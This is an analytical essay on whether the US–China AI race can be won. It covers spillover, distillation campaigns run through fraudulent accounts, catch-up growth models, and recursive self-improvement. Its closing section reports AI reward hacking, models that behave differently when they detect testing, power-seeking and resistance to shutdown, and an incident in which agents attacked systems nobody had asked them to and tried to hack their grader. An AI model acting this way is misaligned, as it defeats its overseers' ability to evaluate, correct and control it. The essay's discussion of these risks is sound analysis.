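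China's government preferred applications before the chip shortage, so US chip controls may have strengthened that preference but can't have created it. According to American Affairs, AI first appeared in a national policy document in 2015, in the Internet+ plan, which emphasized its use in cars, factories and homes. The United States did not impose its broad controls on advanced chips until October 2022.

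Chinese companies, by contrast, still want more of the best chips. Graylin reports that they train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. They would be unlikely to do this if they had given up on the frontier, and with more chips they would probably build larger models. Giving models away and competing on efficiency suits the state, and Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argued in the DigiChina forum on the plan that it also makes commercial sense when compute is scarce.

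Beijing caused part of the shortage itself. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by as much as half for some data centres that use Chinese processors. A government that expected a decisive event within two or three years would be unlikely to accept worse chips now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. It might do so if it feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, but even then it would have good reason to stock up first. These policies are probably the best evidence that Beijing does not expect such an event soon, although it could be wrong or change its mind.

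### Chinese objections to the word "race"

Days after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the official weekly Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by the Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná. Paraná calls the language of a race "not politically neutral", because Americans use it to argue for data centres, energy projects and light regulation. He warns that if each side assumes any restraint will help the other, both will speed up. He accepts that the rivalry is real and doesn't expect it to soften.

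China's government has an obvious interest in this argument. American export controls depend on the belief that the United States must not let China catch up, and they would be harder to defend if Americans stopped thinking of AI as a race. Graylin found that export controls and blacklists had become his Chinese contacts' main grievance. Beijing also wants developing countries to adopt its models, and they are more likely to welcome a shared public good than a Chinese victory. But Beijing writes of "fierce international competition" in the Five-Year Plan, which is addressed to its own officials. Paraná's argument may still be sound, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at Cambridge, also emphasizes it.

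Other writers in China reject the American goal of superintelligence but still want China to win. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps improving at his trade. Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials, expects the American AI bubble to burst. Yet he urges China to capture foreign markets with subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure, "even at a loss if necessary".

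This is very close to what some American officials mean by winning. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and cared more about keeping the world on American technology. David Sacks set that goal at 80 percent of the market. If a company in Indonesia builds its products on Qwen and runs them on Huawei's chips, Di and Sacks would both count it as a gain for China.

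## How long does a lead in AI last?

When an American laboratory builds the best AI model, Chinese laboratories usually match it within months. American laboratories have stayed ahead by continuing to build better models. A country can therefore lead for years even though none of its models stays in front for long. How soon rivals catch up depends largely on spillover, the spread of technical knowledge from the leader through publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

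### How knowledge gets out

Rivals can learn a lot from published research. Arbel and Tokson give the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that American companies now share less of their most advanced research as the costs of compute grow.

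A developer that releases an open-weight model gives away the result of its training, though not necessarily the method. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, so it didn't have to train them from scratch. Meta could download R1, but it still reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made it.

Rivals can copy abilities from a closed model through distillation. They ask the stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude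 in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at writing software and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which is good training material for a reasoning model.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was under way. Within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model, so Anthropic's head start over this kind of copying was about a day. But these figures measure how heavily the laboratories queried Anthropic's models, not how much their own models improved as a result. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it wants tight limits on chip sales to China and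 argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying. Chan considers the campaigns serious but doubts that they fully explain China's progress, since distillation improves a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published real innovations.

In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) used distillation, training an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba on tens of thousands of worked solutions from OpenAI's o1 models. Ten weeks after OpenAI had announced o1, their model solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, compared with 12 for the preview version of o1 and 21 for o1-mini, another model in the same family. They warned that the abilities of the original model limit those of the distilled one. A laboratory that only distils can get close to the leader but will have trouble passing it.

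Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas have already failed. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) hypothesizes that one company's spending on AI raises the productivity of others that hire its staff, because people gain such expertise mainly by working where the technology is most advanced. The hypothesis is about companies rather than countries, but Tencent presumably had a similar reason for hiring its chief AI scientist from OpenAI.

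Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag on that model overnight. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in privately owned, networked data centres, which makes them easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified buildings. They know of at least one breach in which intruders stole proprietary data from a major AI company, and suspect that others went unnoticed. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and would have to break in again when the next one came out.

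Rivals can also learn from a company's success that something can be done, even if the company reveals almost nothing about its methods. A laboratory with ten plausible ideas and enough chips to test two saves a lot of time if someone else has shown which one works.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, the school competition that Huang and colleagues also used, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, up from 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. But it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that the model improved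 steadily with more training and more time to think.

Researchers had long speculated that models would do better if they could think for longer. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 showed that this works on a large scale, so competitors could redirect their efforts to "a confirmed target". Qin and colleagues started trying to reproduce o1 the day it was announced, according to the first part of their *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). By October 8, less than four weeks later, they had achieved a modest result with a training method that used only 327 examples and beat the conventional one by about eight points on a standard set of mathematics problems.

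DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved 79.8 percent of the same AIME problems. The paper also explains a training method that worked about as well as the one OpenAI had kept secret, and may be the same. The researchers started with DeepSeek's existing general model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, which were scored automatically, mostly on whether they were correct. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that had scored above the group's average.

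The size of each adjustment depends on how unusual the answer's score is. The procedure subtracts the group's average from the score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common failure does. An early version trained only in this way, without examples of good reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME.

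Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the general model it was built on. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' answers. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their general model learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This could explain why the model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure DeepSeek was telling the truth. But other laboratories had since tried the method, and their results suggested it worked well enough without copying.

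The 130-day gap is an imperfect measure of spillover. DeepSeek's researchers had published the core of their training technique early in 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1, so some of their work did not depend on it. OpenAI released the full version of o1 only in December and announced its successor, o3, later that month, so although R1 caught up with o1 very quickly, OpenAI was still ahead.

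Knowledge then flowed from China to the United States. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. American laboratories could read the R1 paper as easily as Chinese laboratories could. A leader worried about spillover should also count what it gains from its rivals' publications.

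### A simple model of catching up

Economists have studied this kind of catching up for decades. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. They proposed that people improve their methods faster the further they are behind the best known technology, because they have more to learn, and that education speeds this up.

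The model, applied to AI, has a leader at level T and a follower at level A. The leader's level grows at a constant rate g. The follower's level grows according to dA/dt = k(T − A), where k is the speed at which the follower absorbs what the leader knows. A follower that is far behind improves quickly and closes some of the gap. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, and the follower slows down until it grows at the same rate as the leader. At that point gA = k(T − A), so the gap as a share of the follower's level, (T − A)/A, is g/k.

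The lag L is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The leader is now ahead by a factor of T/A = 1 + g/k, and its level grows by a factor of e^(gL) in L months, so L = ln(1 + g/k)/g.

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a growth rate g of 0.1925 a month. If k is 0.3, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.64 and the lag is about 2.6 months. If the leader doubles its rate of progress, the factor rises to 2.28 but the lag falls to about 2.1 months. The follower's models are then further behind in what they can do, but the follower reaches each achievement sooner after the leader does.

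The value of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured k, and it is probably too high. Lags close to the four and seven months that analysts have estimated require a k of about 0.17 or 0.07.

| Speed of absorption (k, per month) | Lag if the leader doubles every 3.6 months | Leader ahead by a factor of | Lag if the leader doubles every 1.8 months | Leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
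| 0.30 | 2.6 months | 1.64 | 2.1 months | 2.28 |
| 0.17 | 3.9 months | 2.13 | 3.1 months | 3.27 |
| 0.07 | 6.9 months | 3.75 | 4.9 months | 6.50 |

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up often pulls its competitors along. This model supports them if the lead is measured in months, but not if it is measured by how many times more capable the leader is. A government that fears a particular capability, such as automated hacking, would care about how many months pass before its rival has it too. The capability ratio matters more to a government that expects the more capable side to win a confrontation on any given day.

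Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". This one leaves out the follower's own research, so the follower can never overtake the leader. It also holds k and g constant, but a company can lower k by closing fraudulent accounts or publishing less, and g would change if AI began to speed up AI research.

The assumption that a larger gap always makes catching up easier is just as doubtful. A laboratory very far behind may lack the equipment or experience to use what the leader knows. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, used the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 to compare the original model with one in which spillover weakens as the distance grows. The second model fit the data better. By its estimates, 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them fell further behind.

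With k = 0.3 and no research of its own, a follower in the second model settles about 5.3 months behind a leader that doubles every 3.6 months. If the leader doubles every 1.8 months, the follower falls further and further behind, because the leader's growth rate (0.385) exceeds the fastest rate at which the follower can absorb knowledge (0.3). So the result that acceleration shortens the lag depends on the follower's ability to absorb knowledge however far behind it is. China's laboratories have highly trained researchers, and nothing suggests that they have trouble understanding American work. If they ever did fall steadily further behind in this way, a shortage of chips would be the more likely cause.

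*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the follower's own research and considers a leader that stops. A follower six months behind takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has fewer new ideas to copy as it gets closer. In the main example it takes 12 months. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calculates from them that spillover supplies about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. This share is sensitive to the assumed lead. In a simpler version of the calculation, it is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Compute has a larger effect, since a follower with as much of it as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

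### Two leads that lasted

Extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft are the best examples of technology that doesn't leak quickly. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce light of a very short wavelength, and almost perfectly smooth mirrors direct that light onto the silicon. A competitor can read about all this, but it still has to find suppliers who can make such mirrors and lasers, and engineers who know from experience why the machines break down.

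The first Trump administration got sales of extreme ultraviolet machines to China blocked. Chinese factories have had to use older machines that need several passes to print the same pattern, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but he thinks practical use is probably still years away. Even this lead may therefore end, though it will have lasted far longer than a lead in models.

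The theory behind stealth aircraft was public before anyone had built one. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the mathematics of how edges scatter radar waves in 1962. Engineers at the American company Lockheed came across a translation in the 1970s and used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union collapsed without putting a stealth fighter into service, and China's first, the J-20, followed in 2017. Building a stealth aircraft depended mostly on materials, computing, precise manufacturing and a great deal of money, and only a little on knowing the theory.

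AI models differ from these machines in two ways. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, while every lithography machine and aircraft has to be built. AI companies also sell access to their best models to almost anyone, so a rival can query them millions of times. The United States has never sold its best stealth fighter, even to its allies. Anthropic went some way towards this kind of restriction by limiting access to Mythos, which makes the model harder for rivals to distil. But a laboratory that keeps its best model from most customers gives up most of the income from it.

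### Does compute slow the spread?

Compute makes AI more like lithography, because frontier models run on chips that only a few factories can make. According to Chan, four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned to spend just over $53 billion in three years. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so limiting chip sales should slow it too.

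Arbel and Tokson see the opposite trend. In their view, the American lead before o1 rested on compute, and o1 moved the contest to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. R1's low cost partly supports this view. But OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more compute, both in training and while answering, so a Chinese laboratory that learns the method from a paper may lack the compute to use it on the same scale. Chinese models will probably stay close to American ones in quality, while American companies will be able to run many more copies of their models.

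How long that advantage lasts depends on Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of it. Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may have sped up the country's chip industry in the longer run. Still, this lead will probably last for years rather than months as long as Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking machines.

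### Do customers stay with the leader?

A company could turn a lead of only a few months into a permanent one if it won customers who never left. This happened in social media, where people joined Facebook because their friends were on it and each new member gave others a reason to join. Economists call this a network effect. The economist Jason Furman told Sweet that chatbots have no such effect so far. One person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Claude, and neither loses anything. Switching is also fairly easy. Investors have valued the leading laboratories as if the winner would take most of the market, but Furman considers that far from certain.

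Furman compares the laboratories to engineers who raise a car's top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but someone who only needs to go 100 does not. If AI develops this way, the best model will matter to fewer and fewer customers, and a follower can serve everyone else. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". A defender's model that finds 95 percent of the flaws in a system is of little help if the attacker's model finds the other 5 percent. These exceptions concern governments more than most customers, so a lead can matter to national security even if it brings no lasting advantage in the market.

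A Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau, had gone further in April 2023. He argued in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that protects a company from its competitors. He thought Google was losing its edge to open models, such as Meta's recently leaked Llama, rather than to OpenAI. Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), noting that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

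Sernau was about half right. Open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and Llama lost its place to Alibaba's Qwen, which fits his argument. But Chan notes that American companies have earned far more from closed models than Chinese companies have from open ones. Many customers will evidently pay for a lead of a few months, as long as the seller keeps renewing it.

Leaders could also entrench themselves without network effects. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with more customers can spend more on the next one. It can also use its customers' conversations to find and fix the model's failures. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, can answer each question more cheaply than one that has to buy them. Customers may also find it harder to switch once an AI agent has spent two years learning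 how their office works. Google has kept a long lead in search even though nobody needs their friends to use the same search engine, so it is risky to rely on Furman's argument alone.

These advantages would protect companies from new competitors, but they would do less to settle the contest between the two countries. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and Chinese laboratories have a very large home market where they can find customers and learn from them. American companies could entrench themselves in much of the world and still face Chinese rivals they couldn't drive out.

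### Adoption and the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people focus too much on who invents first. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. On this view, a lead in models could last only months and matter little, while a lead in adoption could last decades because it depends on training many engineers and reorganising companies.

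Britain in the Industrial Revolution is one of Ding's main cases. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that the spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the British economy put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. This spread was slower than the rise of cotton textiles, the new industry that popular accounts concentrate on. Britain had many mechanics and engineers who could adapt machines from one trade to another. A French manufacturer could buy or copy a British machine, but not the workforce that maintained and improved thousands of them.

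The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* applies the argument to AI. Ding believes that leading policymakers in both countries have drawn the wrong lessons from history, because they treat the competition as a race to the next great discovery and assume the rest will be easy. This criticism fits some American talk about AGI well but is less fair to Beijing, which has since set targets for using AI in almost every part of the economy.

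Ding's thesis is hard to test because there have been very few industrial revolutions, and each has several possible explanations. Britain also had cheap coal and high wages, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines, so its skilled mechanics may have been partly a result of mechanisation rather than its cause. The thesis may also apply less to AI. The technologies Ding studied took decades to spread, since people had to install every machine and learn to use it, but AI agents can already write software and may come to do much of the work of fitting AI into a business. If they do, the country with the best models and the most chips to run them could also become the fastest adopter.

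## Could superintelligence be a finish line?

The strongest case that someone can win the race rests on the possibility that AI takes over AI research. A system that is good at AI research would help build a better one, which would be better at research too. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. The first laboratory to build such a system would improve faster than its rivals, and its small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese laboratories have usually matched each leading American model within months, but people did most of the research behind those models, so past lags may be a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over.

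### From Bostrom to Amodei

Nick Bostrom set out the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of progress as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply all the effort at first. Once the system supplies a good part of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

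Bostrom argued that the leading project's chance of a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence and how far the leader is ahead of the next project. If the transition takes a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence before the runner-up starts the transition. If it takes ten years, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom wrote about projects rather than countries, so the winner could just as well be a company.

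Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a forecast about the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Laboratories would then run millions of copies day and night, which might make a decade of progress in a year or less. He compared the possible military effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far more advanced weapons routed the Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He has since started an investment fund based on the same outlook, which gives him a financial interest in it.

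The idea quickly reached Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the belief behind such proposals, that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win because they will use it for strategic gain.

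Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) compares two scenarios for that year, by which the company expects AI to have become transformative. In the better one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and disrupts distillation, and democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier or pass it. Anthropic's argument starts with compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to improve its algorithms. As models take over the experiments, better models find those improvements faster. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

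Anthropic's argument adds chips to the feedback Bostrom described. Although Anthropic is one of the most forceful advocates of an American lead, it doesn't conclude that anyone will win for good. It warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more widely abroad.

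Four months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the feedback had begun. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to slow down in response, but he thought American companies could slow only as much as their lead over China allowed. His reason, which Bauschard quotes, was that China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

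Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, which is a good reason to look for evidence beyond Amodei's word.

### How a small lead could explode

A simple growth model shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Let A be the capability of the leader's AI, and suppose it grows according to dA/dt = cA^(1+p). The constant c sets the general speed of research, and p measures the strength of the feedback. Capability then grows at a proportional rate of cA^p.

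If p is 0, this rate never changes, and capability doubles at regular intervals. If p is negative, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than AI's ability to find them. If p is positive, every gain speeds up the next, and the equation gives infinite capability at a definite date, T. No machine will be infinitely capable, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the growth before T.

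If a follower is on the same path, L months behind, and p is 0, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at e^(cL). If p is negative, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With a p of −1, for example, capability rises by the same amount every month, so a follower that starts three months late has half the leader's capability six months after the leader starts, and 95 percent of it after five years. If p is positive, the ratio is ((T − t + L)/(T − t))^(1/p), where t is the present date, and it grows without limit as t approaches T. The table gives the result for a p of 1.

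| Months before the explosion date | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.13 times | 1.38 times |
| 12 | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 10 times |

A race heading for an explosion could look close until its last few months. A year before the explosion, a leader with a three-month head start is only 25 percent ahead. David Sacks took the close competition of 2025 as evidence against forecasts that one model would come to dominate the others, but this evidence is weaker than he thought.

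The same calculation should worry anyone who hopes to win, because the follower reaches superintelligence only three months after the leader. If both then run into the same physical limits, the leader's advantage shrinks towards nothing. To win, the leader would have to use its enormous advantage to do something irreversible within about three months.

The lag would grow if the follower had less compute. With a p of 1, the time left before the explosion is 1/(cA). Suppose two countries are equally capable, and the one with more chips is 12 months from the explosion. If the speed of research is proportional to compute, a rival with a seventh of the chips would need 84 months. This is the strongest form of Anthropic's argument. In practice, the United States has had about seven times China's compute and has led by only months, partly because followers copy. The lag would stretch to years only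 if copying became much harder than it has been.

### Is AI already improving itself?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Amodei used the term more loosely in September for something already under way. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research for years before it does all of the research itself.

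Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the work AI does. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure was under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

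Research also takes judgment about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

The best outside check comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's unpublished data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica,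 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

These estimates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

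The company's own estimate was similar. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

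AI is therefore speeding up AI research, at least at one laboratory. It's much harder to tell whether p is positive, but METR's task lengths allow a rough guess. They rose from about four minutes for a Claude model in March 2024 to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, roughly 400-fold, while the doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6 months. If feedback alone had caused this, p would be about 0.11 and the explosion date about four years away. This isn't a forecast, because companies also bought many more chips over the same period, and p might be zero or negative after accounting for those chips.

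Feedback can also be real but weak. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Years of modest gains could therefore give way abruptly to large ones, or the modest gains could continue indefinitely if the last 10 percent is work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run to finish or a power line to be built.

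Outlook Business reports that Anthropic itself lists chip fabrication, the electricity grid and the bandwidth between chips among the possible constraints. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him and other sceptics, many of whom stress the gap between an agent that writes code on request and one that runs the entire research effort. But according to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

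A shortage of compute would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would also make the American lead more durable, since the United States has most of the chips. Someone who expects both an explosion and a lasting American lead must therefore believe that limited compute will hold back China but not the United States. This is possible, since the United States has seven times as many chips as China, but it is a narrower claim than that AI will improve itself.

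### From a better model to dominance

If an American laboratory built a superintelligence several months before anyone in China, the United States would still have to turn it into geopolitical power. The biggest obstacle would be nuclear weapons, because China could deter an American attack without equally good AI as long as enough of its warheads would survive the attack.

Some analysts think advanced AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The attacker also has almost no room for error. A first strike that destroyed 99 percent of 600 warheads, roughly China's number in 2025, would leave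 six to fire at American cities.

*Triple Risk*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that Fearon is too quick to discount a threat because people can't yet conceive of it. It points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare has since become a real risk. It also mentions a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but it doesn't help anyone planning for victory, because a president who ordered such a strike would have to be confident that it would work, and nobody could test it beforehand.

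Most weapons also have to be manufactured. Bauschard objects to Amodei's example of AI-driven drones because a drone force needs minerals, components, factories and trained units, none of which come from a high benchmark score. This is a good reason not to expect an American lead in models to bring quick military dominance, but it is less reassuring about the danger Amodei described, because China already has the factories.

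Production can use up much of a head start, as America's nuclear monopoly shows. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. By then half of the monopoly was over, and the country still had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might speed up production by designing better factories and robots, but someone would have to build those too, and a three-month lead leaves little time to do it.

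Software doesn't have this problem. Anthropic expects a government to be able to deploy a new ability, such as finding security flaws or coordinating a swarm of drones, within weeks. A short lead is therefore most likely to be decisive in hacking, where a country could attack thousands of systems at once without building anything. Such an attack could do enormous damage and might set back the victim's AI programme, but it would probably not disarm the victim. As Arbel and Tokson noted, many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks.

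The rival wouldn't simply wait, either. Its spies could steal the leader's model, which is why Aschenbrenner urged American laboratories to tighten their security.

China could also attack before the United States was ready. States have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

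Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis because of its chip factories. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. The leading country could try to avoid this by keeping its progress secret, but it would have to reveal its superintelligence to intimidate its rival or make demands, and the rival would then have a reason to strike while it still could.

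### The winner could be the AI

The argument so far assumes that a superintelligence would do what its owner wanted. Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming this whenever he discusses China, even though Amodei warns elsewhere that AI could escape human control. The charge is slightly unfair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run this risk too, and that they could dominate democracies if they avoided it. But many politicians who promise to win the race do assume that they could control a superintelligence.

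Developers can reward what a model does but can't directly choose why it does it. Suppose a training procedure rewards a model for high scores on a programming test. The model may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to exploit flaws in the test, and its scores can look the same either way. The difference appears only later, in situations the test didn't cover. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do.

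A superintelligence with the wrong goals could be dangerous without hating anyone, because gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Amodei's second reason for slowing down, besides the acceleration, was an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

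Recursive self-improvement would make such faults harder to catch. If each model builds the next, a rare fault in one can pass to its successors while people understand less and less of the process. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that such cases could grow more frequent "until we lose control of them".

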